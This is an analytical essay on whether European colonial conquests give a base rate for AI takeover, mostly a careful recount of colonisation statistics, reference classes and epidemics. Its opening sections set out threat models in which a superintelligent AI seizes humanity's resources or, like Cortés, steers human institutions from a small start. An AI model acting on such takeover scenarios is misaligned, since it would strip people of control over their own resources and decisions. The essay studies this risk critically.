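# Outcomes of contact between technologically unequal human societies as a base rate for AI

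## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Between the 1460s and the 1930s, a handful of western European states took control of most of the inhabited world. They had better ships and guns than most of the peoples they met, and in many places better-organised armies and finances. Some of these peoples ceased to exist as societies, many more came under foreign rule, and a few kept their own governments but lost the power to set their own tariffs or try foreigners in their own courts. A small number stayed independent. Writers on artificial intelligence have lately used this record as evidence about what would happen to humanity if it built machines more capable than itself.

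Their argument has three steps:

1. When a human society with clearly better technology has come into lasting contact with a weaker one, the weaker society has usually lost its independence, and sometimes its existence.
2. AI systems that outperformed people at planning, research, persuasion and war would stand to humanity as the stronger society stood to the weaker.
3. Humanity would therefore probably lose as well.

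Readers can check the first step against historical records. The second is harder to check because it depends on AI resembling a colonising society. Besides having an advantage, AI would have to share whatever made colonisers win and whatever made them want to. If Europeans prevailed in the Americas largely because their diseases killed the defenders, for instance, then a lead in technology predicts less than step 1 suggests. The word "lose" in step 3 is also vague. The feared outcome is usually called AI takeover, meaning that AI systems gain control over humanity's resources and decisions against human wishes, whether or not anyone survives.

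### Two versions of the argument

In a January 2026 essay, James Miller, an economist at Smith College, catalogued precedents for catastrophe from artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). Two of his first cases are colonial. In Australia, British settlers took land from small, scattered Aboriginal communities and treated their institutions as negligible. Miller thinks a superintelligence could take over key resources with as little regard for human interests. In Mexico, Hernán Cortés led a small expedition that defeated a far more populous empire through timing, terror and alliances with the empire's discontented subjects. Miller reasons that a machine that began with few resources could similarly use its better foresight to steer human institutions.

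These cases support different claims, and a reader could accept either and reject the other. Australia bears on what a stronger party does once the weaker one can no longer force it to pay attention. Miller stresses that this requires no hatred, and that human preferences would stop mattering because people could no longer enforce them. Mexico bears on how a party with almost nothing becomes the stronger one. Miller's list is broad enough to include the Manchu conquest of Ming China in the 1640s, where the conquerors had no general lead in technology and benefited greatly from a rebellion that had already brought the dynasty down.

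In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller cautiously put humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40 percent. He thought the best hope was that even an AI whose goals conflict with ours might find some practical benefit in keeping people alive and leaving them a small part of the universe's resources. People who survived this way would still have lost in the sense of step 3.

Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, used the same history in his last book, *Genesis* (2024), written with Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. A chapter on whether AI might conquer us opens with the Spanish invasion of Mexico in 1519, according to Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025). The Aztec emperor met the newcomers, took their advice, became their hostage and then lost his empire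 to them. Francisco Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors* quotes the book's line that AI, like the conquistadors, is "triggering whispers both of excitement and of mistrust", and adds the Māori of New Zealand to the comparison.

The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2024) took the passage to mean that we are as prepared for AI as the Aztecs were for the Spaniards. The reviewer also complained that it was hard to tell whether the book treats human extinction as a bigger deal than the end of democracy. This complaint is fair and applies to much similar writing.

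In the version of the story that Michigan Public relays, the Aztecs seem to have mistaken the Spaniards for gods. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, disputes this in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). He notes that the idea circulated among the Aztecs for a while, but that most modern historians think few of them took it seriously. If the Aztecs fell even though they could see the Spaniards were only men, rather than because they were credulous, humanity has less reason to hope that being forewarned would help it do better.

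### Base rates and reference classes

The "usually" in step 1 is a claim about a *base rate*, the share of past cases of a given kind that had a given outcome. Forecasters use this share as a starting estimate for a new case. The *reference class* is the set of past cases the new one supposedly belongs to.

Suppose a city wants to know whether its new tram line will open late. The country has built 20 tram lines, and 14 opened late, so the base rate is 70 percent. But the new line will run along a disused railway, as 5 of the 20 did. Only 1 of those 5 opened late, which gives a base rate of 20 percent. Both rates are correct. The narrower class looks more like the new line, but it is so small that one more late opening would have doubled the rate.

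The case for starting from base rates comes mostly from research on how people make decisions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that an estimate based on similar past cases is much more likely to be realistic than an equally skilled estimate based on the details of the current case. Critics usually object that the method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class of past cases that supports its view.

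Different reference classes can give very different estimates of the risk from AI. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Zach Freitas-Groff (2023) collected six reference classes for the arrival of superhuman AI. One was the effect of a newly dominant species on other species, for which his weighted average of the share that goes extinct was 6.69 percent. Another was threats that people have plausibly claimed could cause human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered plagues, for which the average chance of extinction over fifty years was about 0.005 percent. The first figure is more than a thousand times the second. His overall range for human extinction from AI by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff did not include colonial contact among his six classes, and he presents his estimates as rough. He defends the method by arguing that some classes are more plausible than others,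 and that readers can at least see which class an alarming or reassuring number depends on. That defense seems right to me only if people then debate the classes, and he does intend them as the start of a discussion.

### Four outcomes

Freitas-Groff separated extinction from loss of control, and his estimates for loss of control were far higher, at 5 to 60 percent of the resources people now hold. Colonial outcomes have to be divided more finely than that. *Unequal contact* means sustained contact between two human societies when one has a clear advantage in weapons, transport or organisation. The *weaker party* is the society with the technological disadvantage, whatever its size or wealth. Qing China was the weaker party in its 1839 war with Britain, though it had many times Britain's population.

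Weaker parties met four broad fates. The worst was *destruction*, in which most of a people died or dispersed, so that it no longer existed as a self-governing society, even where descendants survived. This happened to the Aboriginal peoples of Tasmania within about three decades of the first British settlement there in 1803. In *colonisation*, an outside power formally ruled the weaker party's territory, as the British Crown ruled India from 1858 to 1947. In *semi-colonial subordination*, a state stayed formally independent but lost control over its tariffs, courts, finance or territory. After its defeat in 1842, Qing China signed treaties that fixed its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. *Retained independence* covers societies that kept these powers or won them back before long. Japan signed similar treaties in the 1850s but had ended them by 1911.

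Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. Ethiopia beat an Italian army in 1896 but fell to another in 1936, for five years. A simple count of who came under European rule also hides large differences between countries. *Determinants and Economic Consequences of Colonization* (Ertan, Putterman and Fiszbein, 2012) correctly lists both China and Japan among the countries that western Europeans never colonised, but the nineteenth century went very differently for the two.

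### European expansion, 1462 to 1936

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1462 | Portuguese settlers occupy the uninhabited Cape Verde islands |
| 1488–1498 | Portuguese ships round southern Africa and then reach India; Columbus crosses the Atlantic in 1492 |
| 1506–1513 | Portugal seizes strategic ports around the Indian Ocean |
| 1519–1521 | Cortés and his local allies conquer the Aztec capital |
| 1532–1572 | Spaniards capture the Inca emperor and, forty years later, crush the last Inca resistance |
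| 1600s | The Dutch, English and French found colonies and trading posts in the Americas and Asia; Oman expels the Portuguese in 1650 |
| 1757 | The English East India Company defeats the ruler of Bengal and begins to build a territorial empire in India |
| 1788 and 1803 | Britain settles mainland Australia, then Tasmania |
| 1839–1842 | Britain defeats Qing China in the First Opium War |
| 1853–1854 | American warships press Japan to open its ports |
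| 1880s–1914 | European states divide nearly all of Africa among themselves |
| 1936 | Italy occupies Ethiopia |

Ertan and colleagues estimate that just before the Second World War, colonies, dependencies and dominions made up two-fifths of the world's land and held a third of its people. Former colonies that were already independent made up another third of the world's land. In many of them, the settlers' descendants had gained independence but the original inhabitants had not.

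The technological gap behind these events varied. In 1500 it was wide in the Americas, where the Aztecs and Incas had states and cities but no steel weapons, and wider in Australia, where people lived by foraging. Across Eurasia it barely existed. The economic historian Angus Maddison found almost identical incomes per head in the major Eurasian civilisations around then, and Ertan and colleagues judge that Europeans could not easily have dominated the Ottoman, Persian, Mughal or Ming empires. For most of the next three centuries, Europeans in Asia held mainly ports and islands. In Africa, malaria and yellow fever helped keep them near the coast.

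After about 1800, industrialisation opened a technological gap almost everywhere. Steamboats carried heavy guns up rivers that sailing ships could not navigate, quinine cut deaths from malaria, and from the 1860s breech-loading rifles, and later machine guns, let small forces defeat much larger armies. A state could fall far behind in these decades just by not changing, and some states were also losing internal cohesion. Even so, *Who was colonized and when?* (Ertan, Fiszbein and Putterman, 2016) found that societies with longer histories of farming and statehood, and with more technology in 1500, were less likely to be colonised.

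"Better technology" therefore covers anything from a slight edge in ships and armour to machine guns against spears, and writers on AI differ over which they mean. Kokotajlo bases his argument on the slight edge, while Miller expects a superintelligence to have a far larger advantage over humanity than Cortés had over the Aztecs.

### Proof that it can happen, and how often it does

Kokotajlo concludes from the conquistadors only that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force with a tiny fraction of the world's resources to conquer large parts of it quickly, and he says his cases prove nothing about AI. He is arguing against the belief that an AI would need overwhelming power, perhaps more than everyone else combined, before it could take over. A few well-documented counterexamples are strong evidence against that belief, even though he went looking for them.

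He still answers the charge of cherry-picking. He points out that three such conquerors came from one small region within a few decades, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so there was no long list of failures against comparable targets. He needs this reply because a single conquest could be a fluke, which would be poor evidence even of what is possible under ordinary conditions.

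Steps 1 and 3 of the argument are claims about what "usually" or "probably" happens, and a collection of conquests is the wrong sort of evidence for them. Miller chose only cases that ended badly, so adding more cases chosen the same way would not help. Estimating a frequency requires including failed conquests and near misses. It also requires a rule for what counts as a case and what counts as losing, preferably fixed before looking at the results, and some allowance for the same few empires recurring as the stronger party.

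Ertan and colleagues' data come closer to this, with 92 of 111 non-European countries colonised at some point. Their main aim was to explain which countries became colonies and when. But they counted modern countries rather than the societies that Europeans met. Tasmania does not appear in the data, and the Aztecs and the Tlaxcalans, who fought on opposite sides in 1521, share the entry for Mexico.

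## What share of weaker societies lost

The figure of 92 out of 111 countries, or 83 percent, is probably the best single base rate available for step 1, but it depends on decisions about what counts as a country, a coloniser and a colony. Some of those decisions barely affect the result, while others would cut it to less than half or raise it above 90 percent.

### The rules behind the 83 percent

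Ertan and colleagues studied all 111 non-European countries that have more than half a million people and usable data. These countries hold 95.4 percent of the population outside Europe. They classed a country as colonised if Belgium, England, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal or Spain took most of its present-day territory at some point between 1462 and 1945. They counted indirect rule through local princes and the territories that Britain and France governed for the League of Nations after the First World War, but not "spheres of influence", where a foreign power claimed privileges without governing.

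They used a lower threshold to date each colony, counting from the first year that a coloniser effectively ruled at least 20 percent of the present-day country. They therefore dated India's colonisation to 1765, although the Portuguese had held Goa since 1510, and Australia's to 1820 rather than 1788. Forts and trading posts did not count, however long they lasted.

Under these rules, 19 countries escaped: Afghanistan, Armenia, Azerbaijan, China, Georgia, Iran, Japan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Liberia, Mongolia, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. They are unevenly spread across regions.

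| Region | Countries | Colonised by western Europeans | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Oceania | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Africa | 46 | 45 | 98% |
| Asia, including Turkey and the Caucasus | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| Total | 111 | 92 | 83% |

Outside Asia, 74 of 75 countries came under western European rule. The one exception, Liberia, is doubtful because an American society founded it in the 1820s as a settlement for free Black Americans, whose descendants dominated the local peoples until a coup in 1980. In Asia, half of the countries came under western European rule. The overall figure of 83 percent averages these two records, so it fits neither well. A better starting estimate is about 50 percent for a new case that seems to resemble the Asian empires and nearly 100 percent for one that seems to resemble the Americas.

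Much of this contrast arises because large parts of Asia were not weaker to begin with, and Ertan and colleagues listed countries whether or not they were the weaker party. Strictly, 83 percent is the share of non-European countries that western Europeans colonised at some time in nearly five centuries. It would be the share of weaker parties that lost only if every country on the list had become a weaker party at some stage, which was close to true by the middle of the nineteenth century.

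### Recounting the countries

Recoding the doubtful cases hardly changes the total. Ertan and colleagues count Ethiopia as colonised because Italy held it for five years from 1936. Treating it as never colonised gives 91 of 111, or 82 percent. They count Taiwan as an escapee, although the Dutch and the Spanish had small settlements there in the 1600s. The comparison of country groups in their conclusion includes only 18 escapees, which fits a count with Taiwan as a colony. That count gives 93 of 111, or 84 percent.

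Cape Verde and Mauritius had no inhabitants when Europeans settled them, so neither had a society that could have lost. Removing both gives 90 of 109, which is still 83 percent. Britain and France took what are now Iraq, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria from the Ottoman Empire between 1917 and 1920, so the inhabitants went from one outside ruler to another. Removing these five instead gives 87 of 106, or 82 percent.

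Leaving out the Americas and Oceania makes a larger difference. Ertan and colleagues report that 62 of the 81 countries in their Old World subsample were colonised, or 77 percent. Their table lists 82 countries in Africa and Asia, 63 of them colonised, so they apparently dropped one more country without naming it. The share rounds to 77 percent either way.

The choice of which colonisers to count matters more. Nine of the 19 countries counted as uncolonised were ruled by empires that Ertan and colleagues chose to leave out. Russia ruled Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, and Japan ruled Korea and Taiwan. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of western European overseas empires, but makes little sense for a question about weaker societies in general, because people in Tashkent and Seoul lost their independence just as people in Delhi did.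 Including these nine raises the number of colonised countries to 101 of 111, or 91 percent, and the share of Asian countries colonised from half to three-quarters.

The ten remaining countries are Afghanistan, China, Iran, Japan, Liberia, Mongolia, Nepal, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. Several of them belong under semi-colonial subordination. China, Iran and the Ottoman Empire, whose core became Turkey, all had to let foreign courts try foreigners and lost some control over their tariffs or finances. If these three count as losers, the total is 104, or 94 percent. Siam (now Thailand) accepted similar treaties from 1855 and recovered its full powers only in the 1930s. Britain controlled Afghanistan's foreign relations for about forty years until 1919. Adding Siam and Afghanistan gives 106, or 95 percent, although Siam fits equally well under retained independence.

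Scholars have not agreed on how to classify these states. Fenske, Gupta and Mukhopadhyay, who study the effect of British rule on India's economy, note that the 2016 article by Ertan and colleagues codes neither China nor Thailand as colonised. Yet they themselves describe China as a place where colonisation was "later and lighter" than in India. Classifying by country can also produce odd results, as in Ertan and colleagues' table, which lists Hong Kong as colonised but not China, which lost Hong Kong to Britain in a war.

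| Rule for counting a loss | Lost | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ertan and colleagues' own rules | 92 | 111 | 83% |
| Ethiopia treated as never colonised | 91 | 111 | 82% |
| Taiwan treated as colonised | 93 | 111 | 84% |
| Cape Verde and Mauritius removed | 90 | 109 | 83% |
| Africa and Asia only | 62 | 81 | 77% |
| Russian and Japanese rule also counted | 101 | 111 | 91% |
| The same, plus China, Iran and Turkey as semi-colonial | 104 | 111 | 94% |
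| The same, plus Afghanistan and Siam | 106 | 111 | 95% |

Popular versions count even more broadly. A map on The Society Pages, a sociology site, shows the countries that Europe "colonized, controlled, or influenced" between 1500 and 1960. The accompanying text quotes the journalist Max Fisher, who found only four countries that escaped European colonialism completely, among them Japan, Korea and Thailand. He includes Korea because its coloniser was Japan, and Thailand despite its eighty years of unequal treaties. A rule that counts influence excludes almost no country, so the resulting base rate is weak evidence of whether a society lost anything it would have fought to keep.

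### Counting people instead of countries

All of these counts give China the same weight as Fiji. Weighting by population changes the results a great deal. Angus Maddison estimated that the world had about 438 million people in 1500, of whom about 350 million lived outside Europe and what later became the Soviet Union. He put India, including present-day Pakistan and Bangladesh, at 110 million, China at 103 million and Japan at 15 million.

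China and Japan together held 34 percent of the 350 million, so at most 66 percent could have come under western European rule. Excluding Korea, Persia, Anatolia, Siam and the smaller societies that escaped colonisation lowers the share to around 60 percent. Maddison's figure for the Americas, about 20 million, is at the low end of historians' estimates. If the true figure was 60 million, the colonised share would be about four points higher.

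By 1820 China's population had nearly quadrupled, to 381 million, and Japan's had doubled, to 31 million. Together they made up just over half of the same non-European total, which was then about 817 million. The lands that western Europeans colonised at some time held only about 45 percent of the relevant population in 1820. Counting people instead of countries therefore reduces the base rate to little more than half.

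The population share also depends almost entirely on how one classifies China. Counting China as a loser instead of an escapee raises the share of countries that lost by less than one percentage point, but it raises the share of people, weighted by 1820 population, by 47 points. If China, Iran, Turkey and the lands that Japan later ruled all count as losers, the population share rises above 90 percent. Maddison's numbers are therefore consistent both with the claim that most of the non-European world escaped colonisation and with the claim that nearly all of it was subordinated.

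Counting each country equally measures how a typical society fared, while weighting by population measures how a typical person's society fared. But Qing China made its decisions largely as one state, so despite its 381 million subjects it is roughly one case of how a technological advantage affects the weaker side. A population-weighted figure therefore shows how widespread the losses were, but provides very little evidence of how reliably a technological advantage produced them.

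### Counting at different dates

Western Europeans colonised in two waves, so the share of countries colonised depends heavily on the cutoff date. By the dates in Ertan and colleagues' table, they had colonised 31 of the 111 countries by 1750, or 28 percent. These included all 25 in the Americas but only 6 of the 86 elsewhere: Angola, Cape Verde, Mauritius, Mozambique, the Philippines and Sri Lanka. Cape Verde and Mauritius had been uninhabited, and Angola and Mozambique are only just included because their dates are exactly 1750.

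In 1750 there were good grounds for thinking that the Americas were a special case. European ships had been visiting Africa and Asia for more than 250 years, and most societies there still governed themselves. By 1914, 85 of 111 societies, or 77 percent, had lost self-government. A base rate estimated in 1750 from the Old World record would have been badly wrong about the next 164 years because the technological gap it depended on was about to widen.

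These totals include every country that has ever been a colony, so they don't fall when a colony becomes independent. The number still under foreign rule fell fast after 1945. At the end of 1970, western European states governed five of the 111: Hong Kong and the Portuguese colonies of Angola, Cape Verde, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. This excludes Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), which was still legally British but whose white settlers had declared independence in 1965.

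Colonial rule lasted 149 years on average in Ertan and colleagues' data, from 5 years in Ethiopia to 513 in Cape Verde. Most of the defeated societies outside the settler colonies eventually regained independence in some form. The political scientists Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, who compiled a list of the non-Western states of the nineteenth century, describe countries such as Fiji, Korea and Cambodia as having "died" and been "resurrected", according to *Before Colonization* in the Asian Review of Books.

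However, a country counts as having recovered its independence when its colonial ruler leaves, even if the settlers' descendants take over. The United States left British rule in 1783, but this did not restore the independence of the Cherokee.

### How many societies ceased to exist

The destruction of a society is harder to count than its colonisation because it has no clear date like the start of foreign rule. Ancestry offers an indirect measure. The economists Louis Putterman and David Weil estimated where the ancestors of the present populations of 165 countries, including European ones, were living in 1500. Ertan and colleagues report that in 11.5 percent of these countries, which works out to 19, less than a tenth of the population's ancestry is indigenous.

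As with colonisation, the answer depends on what is counted. About 10 percent of the world's people live in countries where most of the population's ancestors came from another part of the world, while 80 percent live in countries with at least nine-tenths indigenous ancestry. Replacement looks much more common by land area. VoxEU's *Post-Columbian population movements and the roots of world inequality* reports that somewhat over half of the world's inhabited land belongs to countries whose people descend almost entirely from their inhabitants in 1500. The rest divides about equally between countries where less than a tenth of the population is of indigenous descent, including the United States, Canada, Argentina, Brazil, Australia and New Zealand, and countries where the share is in between, including Mexico, Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru. So newcomers' descendants almost entirely replaced the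 earlier population on a little under a quarter of the inhabited land.

But ancestry measures how much of a population was replaced, which can be much less or much more than how much was destroyed. If a country of 10 million people lost 9 million to disease and war and then took in 200,000 settlers, its later population would still have 83 percent indigenous ancestry, assuming both groups grew at the same rate. If a country of 1 million people lost nobody but took in 20 million immigrants, its indigenous ancestry would fall below 5 percent.

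Using present-day ancestry to measure losses causes the same problems in real cases. Mauritius counts as a country with almost no indigenous ancestry because nobody lived there in 1500. In Namibia, German forces killed or starved most of the Herero people between 1904 and 1908, but the country's population today is overwhelmingly of African descent. Tasmania's losses are averaged into the figure for Australia. Some peoples in the countries with the lowest indigenous ancestry still exist and partly govern themselves, as the Navajo do in the United States.

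According to the ancestry figures, descendants of the pre-colonial inhabitants still make up most of the population in most of the countries that Europeans colonised. In some of the world's largest territories, however, newcomers replaced them as the majority. The figures don't show what share of individual peoples were destroyed, because most of those peoples were far smaller than a country.

### States and peoples

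Modern borders are a poor guide to which societies met in 1500 or 1800, so this section uses research on "state death", which counts the states that existed at the time. In *State Death*, a study of two hundred years of invasion and occupation, Tanisha Fazal writes that half of the countries on an 1816 world map no longer exist. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of student notes on an article Fazal published in 2004, gives a figure of 50 deaths among 202 states between 1816 and 2003, or about 25 percent.

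Student notes are a weak source, but the two proportions are compatible. The total of 202 includes the many states founded after 1945, and hardly any state has disappeared since then. Following only the states that already existed in 1816 gives a much higher death rate than pooling them with states that never faced the same dangers.

Neither figure is a base rate for unequal contact, because both include conquests among equals. Prussia and Piedmont, for example, absorbed German and Italian neighbours that had similar weapons. Fazal concludes that a state's survival depended largely on political geography and on changing norms about conquest. According to the Knowt notes, states between two rivals were especially likely to disappear, and the link between power and survival was weak. That weak link counts against step 1, but it was found among recognised states, whose differences in power were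 often much smaller than the gap between a European army and a people without guns.

The share of states lost also depends on how state death is defined. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) defines it as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. Morocco under the French protectorate therefore counts as dead even though its sultan kept his throne, and Afghanistan counts as dead until 1919. Qing China counts as having survived its unequal treaties because it still conducted its own diplomacy, even though foreigners fixed its tariffs. Most other semi-colonial states would also count as survivors under this definition.

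Earlier lists of states left out many non-Western ones, and Butcher and Griffiths set out to fill that gap. Their count falls from its start in 1816–20 as colonial empires expand, but not every state that disappeared fell to a much more technologically advanced society. Among the short-lived states that Asian Review of Books picks out, Dagestan (1834–1859) fell to a much stronger Russian army, while Herat (1829–1863) fell to the ruler of Kabul, whose army had no great technological lead. Small states were always at some risk, so measuring what unequal contact added would require comparing the death rate of states facing industrial empires with that of states facing only their neighbours.

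A list of states is still too narrow, because many of the societies that lost never had a state that outsiders would recognise. The political scientist Douglas Lemke has partly filled this gap by collecting data on groups that have held territory without recognition since 1810. Gleditsch gives Somaliland as a modern example and reports that many arguments about the deaths of states also apply to these groups.

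Other peoples had no central government at all. Australia had about 250 languages in 1788, and Papua New Guinea has more than 800 today, but each country is one entry in Ertan and colleagues' table. Counting each language group separately would almost certainly raise the share that lost above 83 percent, since small stateless peoples lived mostly in the Americas, Oceania, Africa and island Southeast Asia, where Europeans eventually took nearly all the territory. Many small peoples in the countries that escaped European rule also lost their independence, to Chinese, Siamese or Persian rulers. The share that lost therefore appears to rise as the count moves from countries to states to peoples, but the evidence also gets thinner, because the smallest societies left the fewest records of their own.

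### Counting attempts

Country lists record whether a conquest ever succeeded, but not how many times it failed. Ertan and colleagues acknowledge in a note that Asian powers expelled would-be colonisers in a number of cases. Their example is Oman, whose sultan drove out the Portuguese in 1650, but Oman is not among their 111 countries. In 1662 a Chinese force under Zheng Chenggong expelled the Dutch from Taiwan. In 1842 an Afghan uprising destroyed a British army as it retreated from Kabul.

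Some defeats of Europeans took place in countries that the table lists as colonised. The table dates Chile's colonisation to 1540, but in 1598 the Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor, then destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. They kept most of that land until the 1880s, when the army of independent Chile took it. An African army drove the Portuguese off the Zimbabwean plateau in the 1690s, about two centuries before the table's date of 1897 for Zimbabwe. The country count does not include these long periods as successes for the weaker side.

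A simple formula shows how far apart the two kinds of rate can be. Suppose that each attempt to conquer a country succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that the country has fallen after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a one-third chance of success (p = 1/3), a country has a 67 percent chance of surviving the first. The chance that it has fallen is 80 percent after four attempts and 87 percent after five. A loss rate of 83 percent by country is therefore consistent with a failure rate of two-thirds by expedition. These values are only illustrations, since nobody knows the average number of attempts. Real attempts were also not independent. Europeans often came back with better weapons and better knowledge of local politics, so later attempts were probably more likely to succeed.

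This makes the country figure a poor guide to any single encounter. It reflects contests in which the stronger side could fail, withdraw across an ocean and try again decades later, while the weaker side had to win every time. That difference partly explains why the share was so low in 1750 and so high in 1914.

A list of attempts that included failed expeditions would still overstate how often a European force could have beaten a society picked at random. Commanders chose targets that they expected to beat, and they left alone many societies that looked too strong or too poor to be worth the trouble. A list of countries groups societies that beat off an attack with societies that nobody seriously attacked, because it counts both as never colonised. Nepal, for example, fought a war with the British East India Company between 1814 and 1816 and lost territory, while Mongolia never faced a western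 European army.

### How many independent cases there are

Many of the sample's 111 entries record the same events. Spain's conquest of the Inca Empire appears three times, as Peru (1533), Ecuador (1534) and Bolivia (1538). Britain's conquest of the Indian subcontinent also appears three times, as India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. Of the 92 colonised countries, 16 fell to Spain between 1505 and 1564, and another 33 are African countries that a handful of competing European states seized between 1881 and 1912. Together, these two groups make up more than half of the losses. If the Inca Empire had become one modern country instead of several, the same conquest would have added fewer losses to the record.

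Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from each household, since members of a household tend to give similar answers. They calculate an *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as the larger set of related ones:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, m is the number in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the cases within a cluster are. If ρ is 0, cases in the same cluster are no more alike than any others, and the effective size is n. If ρ is 1, every case in a cluster has the same outcome, and the effective size is the number of clusters.

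Suppose, for illustration, that the 111 countries form clusters of 10 and that ρ is 0.5. The denominator is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 111 countries would provide about as much information as 111 / 5.5 ≈ 20 independent ones.

If each region in the first table above is treated as a cluster, the standard calculation on the country data gives a rough ρ of about 0.44, because outcomes were so uniform in the Americas, Oceania and Africa. With an average of 28 countries per region, the effective sample size is only about 9. Four clusters are too few for a reliable estimate, and part of the similarity within regions reflects shared conditions, such as disease and the strength of local states, as well as shared conquerors. Still, the result suggests that the illustrative effective sample size of 20 isn't unduly pessimistic.

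| Assumption | Countries per cluster (m) | ρ | Effective sample size | 95% range around 83% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every country independent | any | 0 | 111 | 75–89% |
| Illustrative, weak similarity | 10 | 0.2 | 40 | 68–92% |
| Illustrative, moderate similarity | 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 62–94% |
| Regions as clusters | 28 | 0.44 | 9 | 50–96% |

The last column shows which underlying rates of loss would fit the observed 83 percent reasonably well for that number of independent cases. These ranges show only how precisely the record would determine the rate if the cases came from a stable process. They leave out the uncertainty from disagreement over China, Russia or what counts as losing, which the earlier recounts suggest is at least as large. Even so, the lowest rate in the column is 50 percent, so clustering alone gives no reason to think that weaker parties usually kept their independence.

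Splitting the same conquests into more countries, states or peoples would add rows to the table but not much information. Better evidence would have to come from expansions that had nothing to do with western Europe. Ertan and colleagues mention the Assyrian, Roman and Mongol empires but set them aside, and the Mongols beat societies with more advanced technology than their own. The Qing destruction of the Dzungars of Central Asia in the 1750s is a better example, because the Qing had far better supply and organisation, though both sides used firearms. In 1835, Māori from New Zealand armed with muskets invaded the Chatham Islands, killed a large part of the Moriori population and enslaved the rest. They had bought the muskets from European traders and crossed on a European ship, so this case is not fully independent of the European conquests.

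## Epidemics and population collapse

Ertan and colleagues count 25 American countries as colonised, more than a quarter of their total. Disease helped the colonisers more in these countries than anywhere else. The population of the Americas probably fell by well over half in the century or so after 1492, largely because of infections that Europeans and enslaved Africans unknowingly carried across the Atlantic. These 25 cases are therefore weaker evidence about technology than 25 cases without epidemics would be. How much weaker depends on whether people died before or after they lost their independence, and on how many would have died from the infections alone.

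### How a virgin-soil epidemic kills

A *virgin-soil epidemic* is an outbreak in a population with no previous exposure to the disease. The historian Alfred Crosby, who popularised the term in 1976, described such populations as "immunologically almost defenseless". However, *Virgin Soils Revisited* (Jones, 2003) points out that almost everyone can mount a strong defence against viruses and bacteria they have never encountered. People in these populations lack the added protection that an earlier infection gives. After a first infection with smallpox or measles, the body can recognise the virus and usually stops a second infection before it causes illness.

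In sixteenth-century Europe these diseases circulated constantly, so most people caught them as children. Many viral infections are milder in childhood, infants have some of their mothers' antibodies, and parents who had survived the disease could nurse a sick child. Many children still died, but most adults were immune.

When smallpox reached a town where nobody had ever had it, parents, farmers and rulers fell ill in the same weeks as the children. Few people were well enough to fetch water or feed the sick, so some people died who would have survived with basic care. If the outbreak came at planting or harvest time, hunger followed. Births also fell, because many young adults had died and the survivors were weak or had lost their partners.

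Iceland shows how many deaths a lack of exposure can cause by itself. The island had too few people for smallpox to persist there, and when the disease returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed 18,000 of about 50,000 people in a year, by Jones's figures. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) gives a lower death rate of 20 to 25 percent. Either rate is very high for a European population that was not being conquered.

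The Americas suffered many such outbreaks. Koch and colleagues name eight major diseases that arrived after 1492, and they treat a death rate of 30 percent as common for a new one. If each disease kills a share m of the people alive when it arrives, the share still alive after n diseases is

(1 − m)^n

With m = 0.3 and n = 8, about 6 percent of the population is left. The formula assumes that every disease reached everyone and that nobody was born between outbreaks, so it overstates the loss wherever people had decades to recover.

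A population can also fall by 90 percent in a century without any dramatic epidemic. Jones calculates that deaths need only exceed births by about 2.3 percent of the population each year, since e^(−0.023 × 100) ≈ 0.1. He thinks some areas may have declined this way, while others clearly collapsed suddenly. We can't tell which happened from the total loss over a century.

### Hispaniola and central Mexico

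Columbus reached Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share, in 1492. Spaniards settled there the next year and soon forced the islanders to mine gold. Koch and colleagues date the first outbreak of disease to 1497, and a census in 1508 counted only 60,000 islanders. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, writes that within a decade of first contact Spaniards were raiding nearby islands for slaves to replace their dying workforce. Smallpox did not arrive until the end of 1518, when few of the original islanders were left.

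In *The Other Slavery* (2016), the historian Andrés Reséndez argues that slavery, overwork and famine killed more people in the Caribbean before 1550 than smallpox, influenza and malaria did. He emphasizes how late smallpox arrived, and he is clearly right that it came too late to cause the main collapse on Hispaniola. His case against disease in general is less secure, because influenza or typhus could have killed many islanders in the 1490s without leaving a diagnosable description. In any case, Spain already ruled the island when smallpox came.

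Smallpox reached central Mexico during the Spanish conquest, when a Spanish fleet from Cuba brought it to the coast near Veracruz in April or May 1520. That August, a judge who had sailed with the fleet reported to the emperor that Cuban islanders on board had infected the local people. The disease spread about 150 miles inland over the summer and reached the Aztec capital in September or October. The Aztec ruler Cuitlahuac, who had driven the Spaniards out of the city that June, died of it around the end of November after eighty days in power. It also killed Maxixcatzin, the Tlaxcalan lord who had kept his people loyal to Cortés. Local annals from Tecamachalco record a "very frightful great smallpox" for 1520 but don't mention the conquest.

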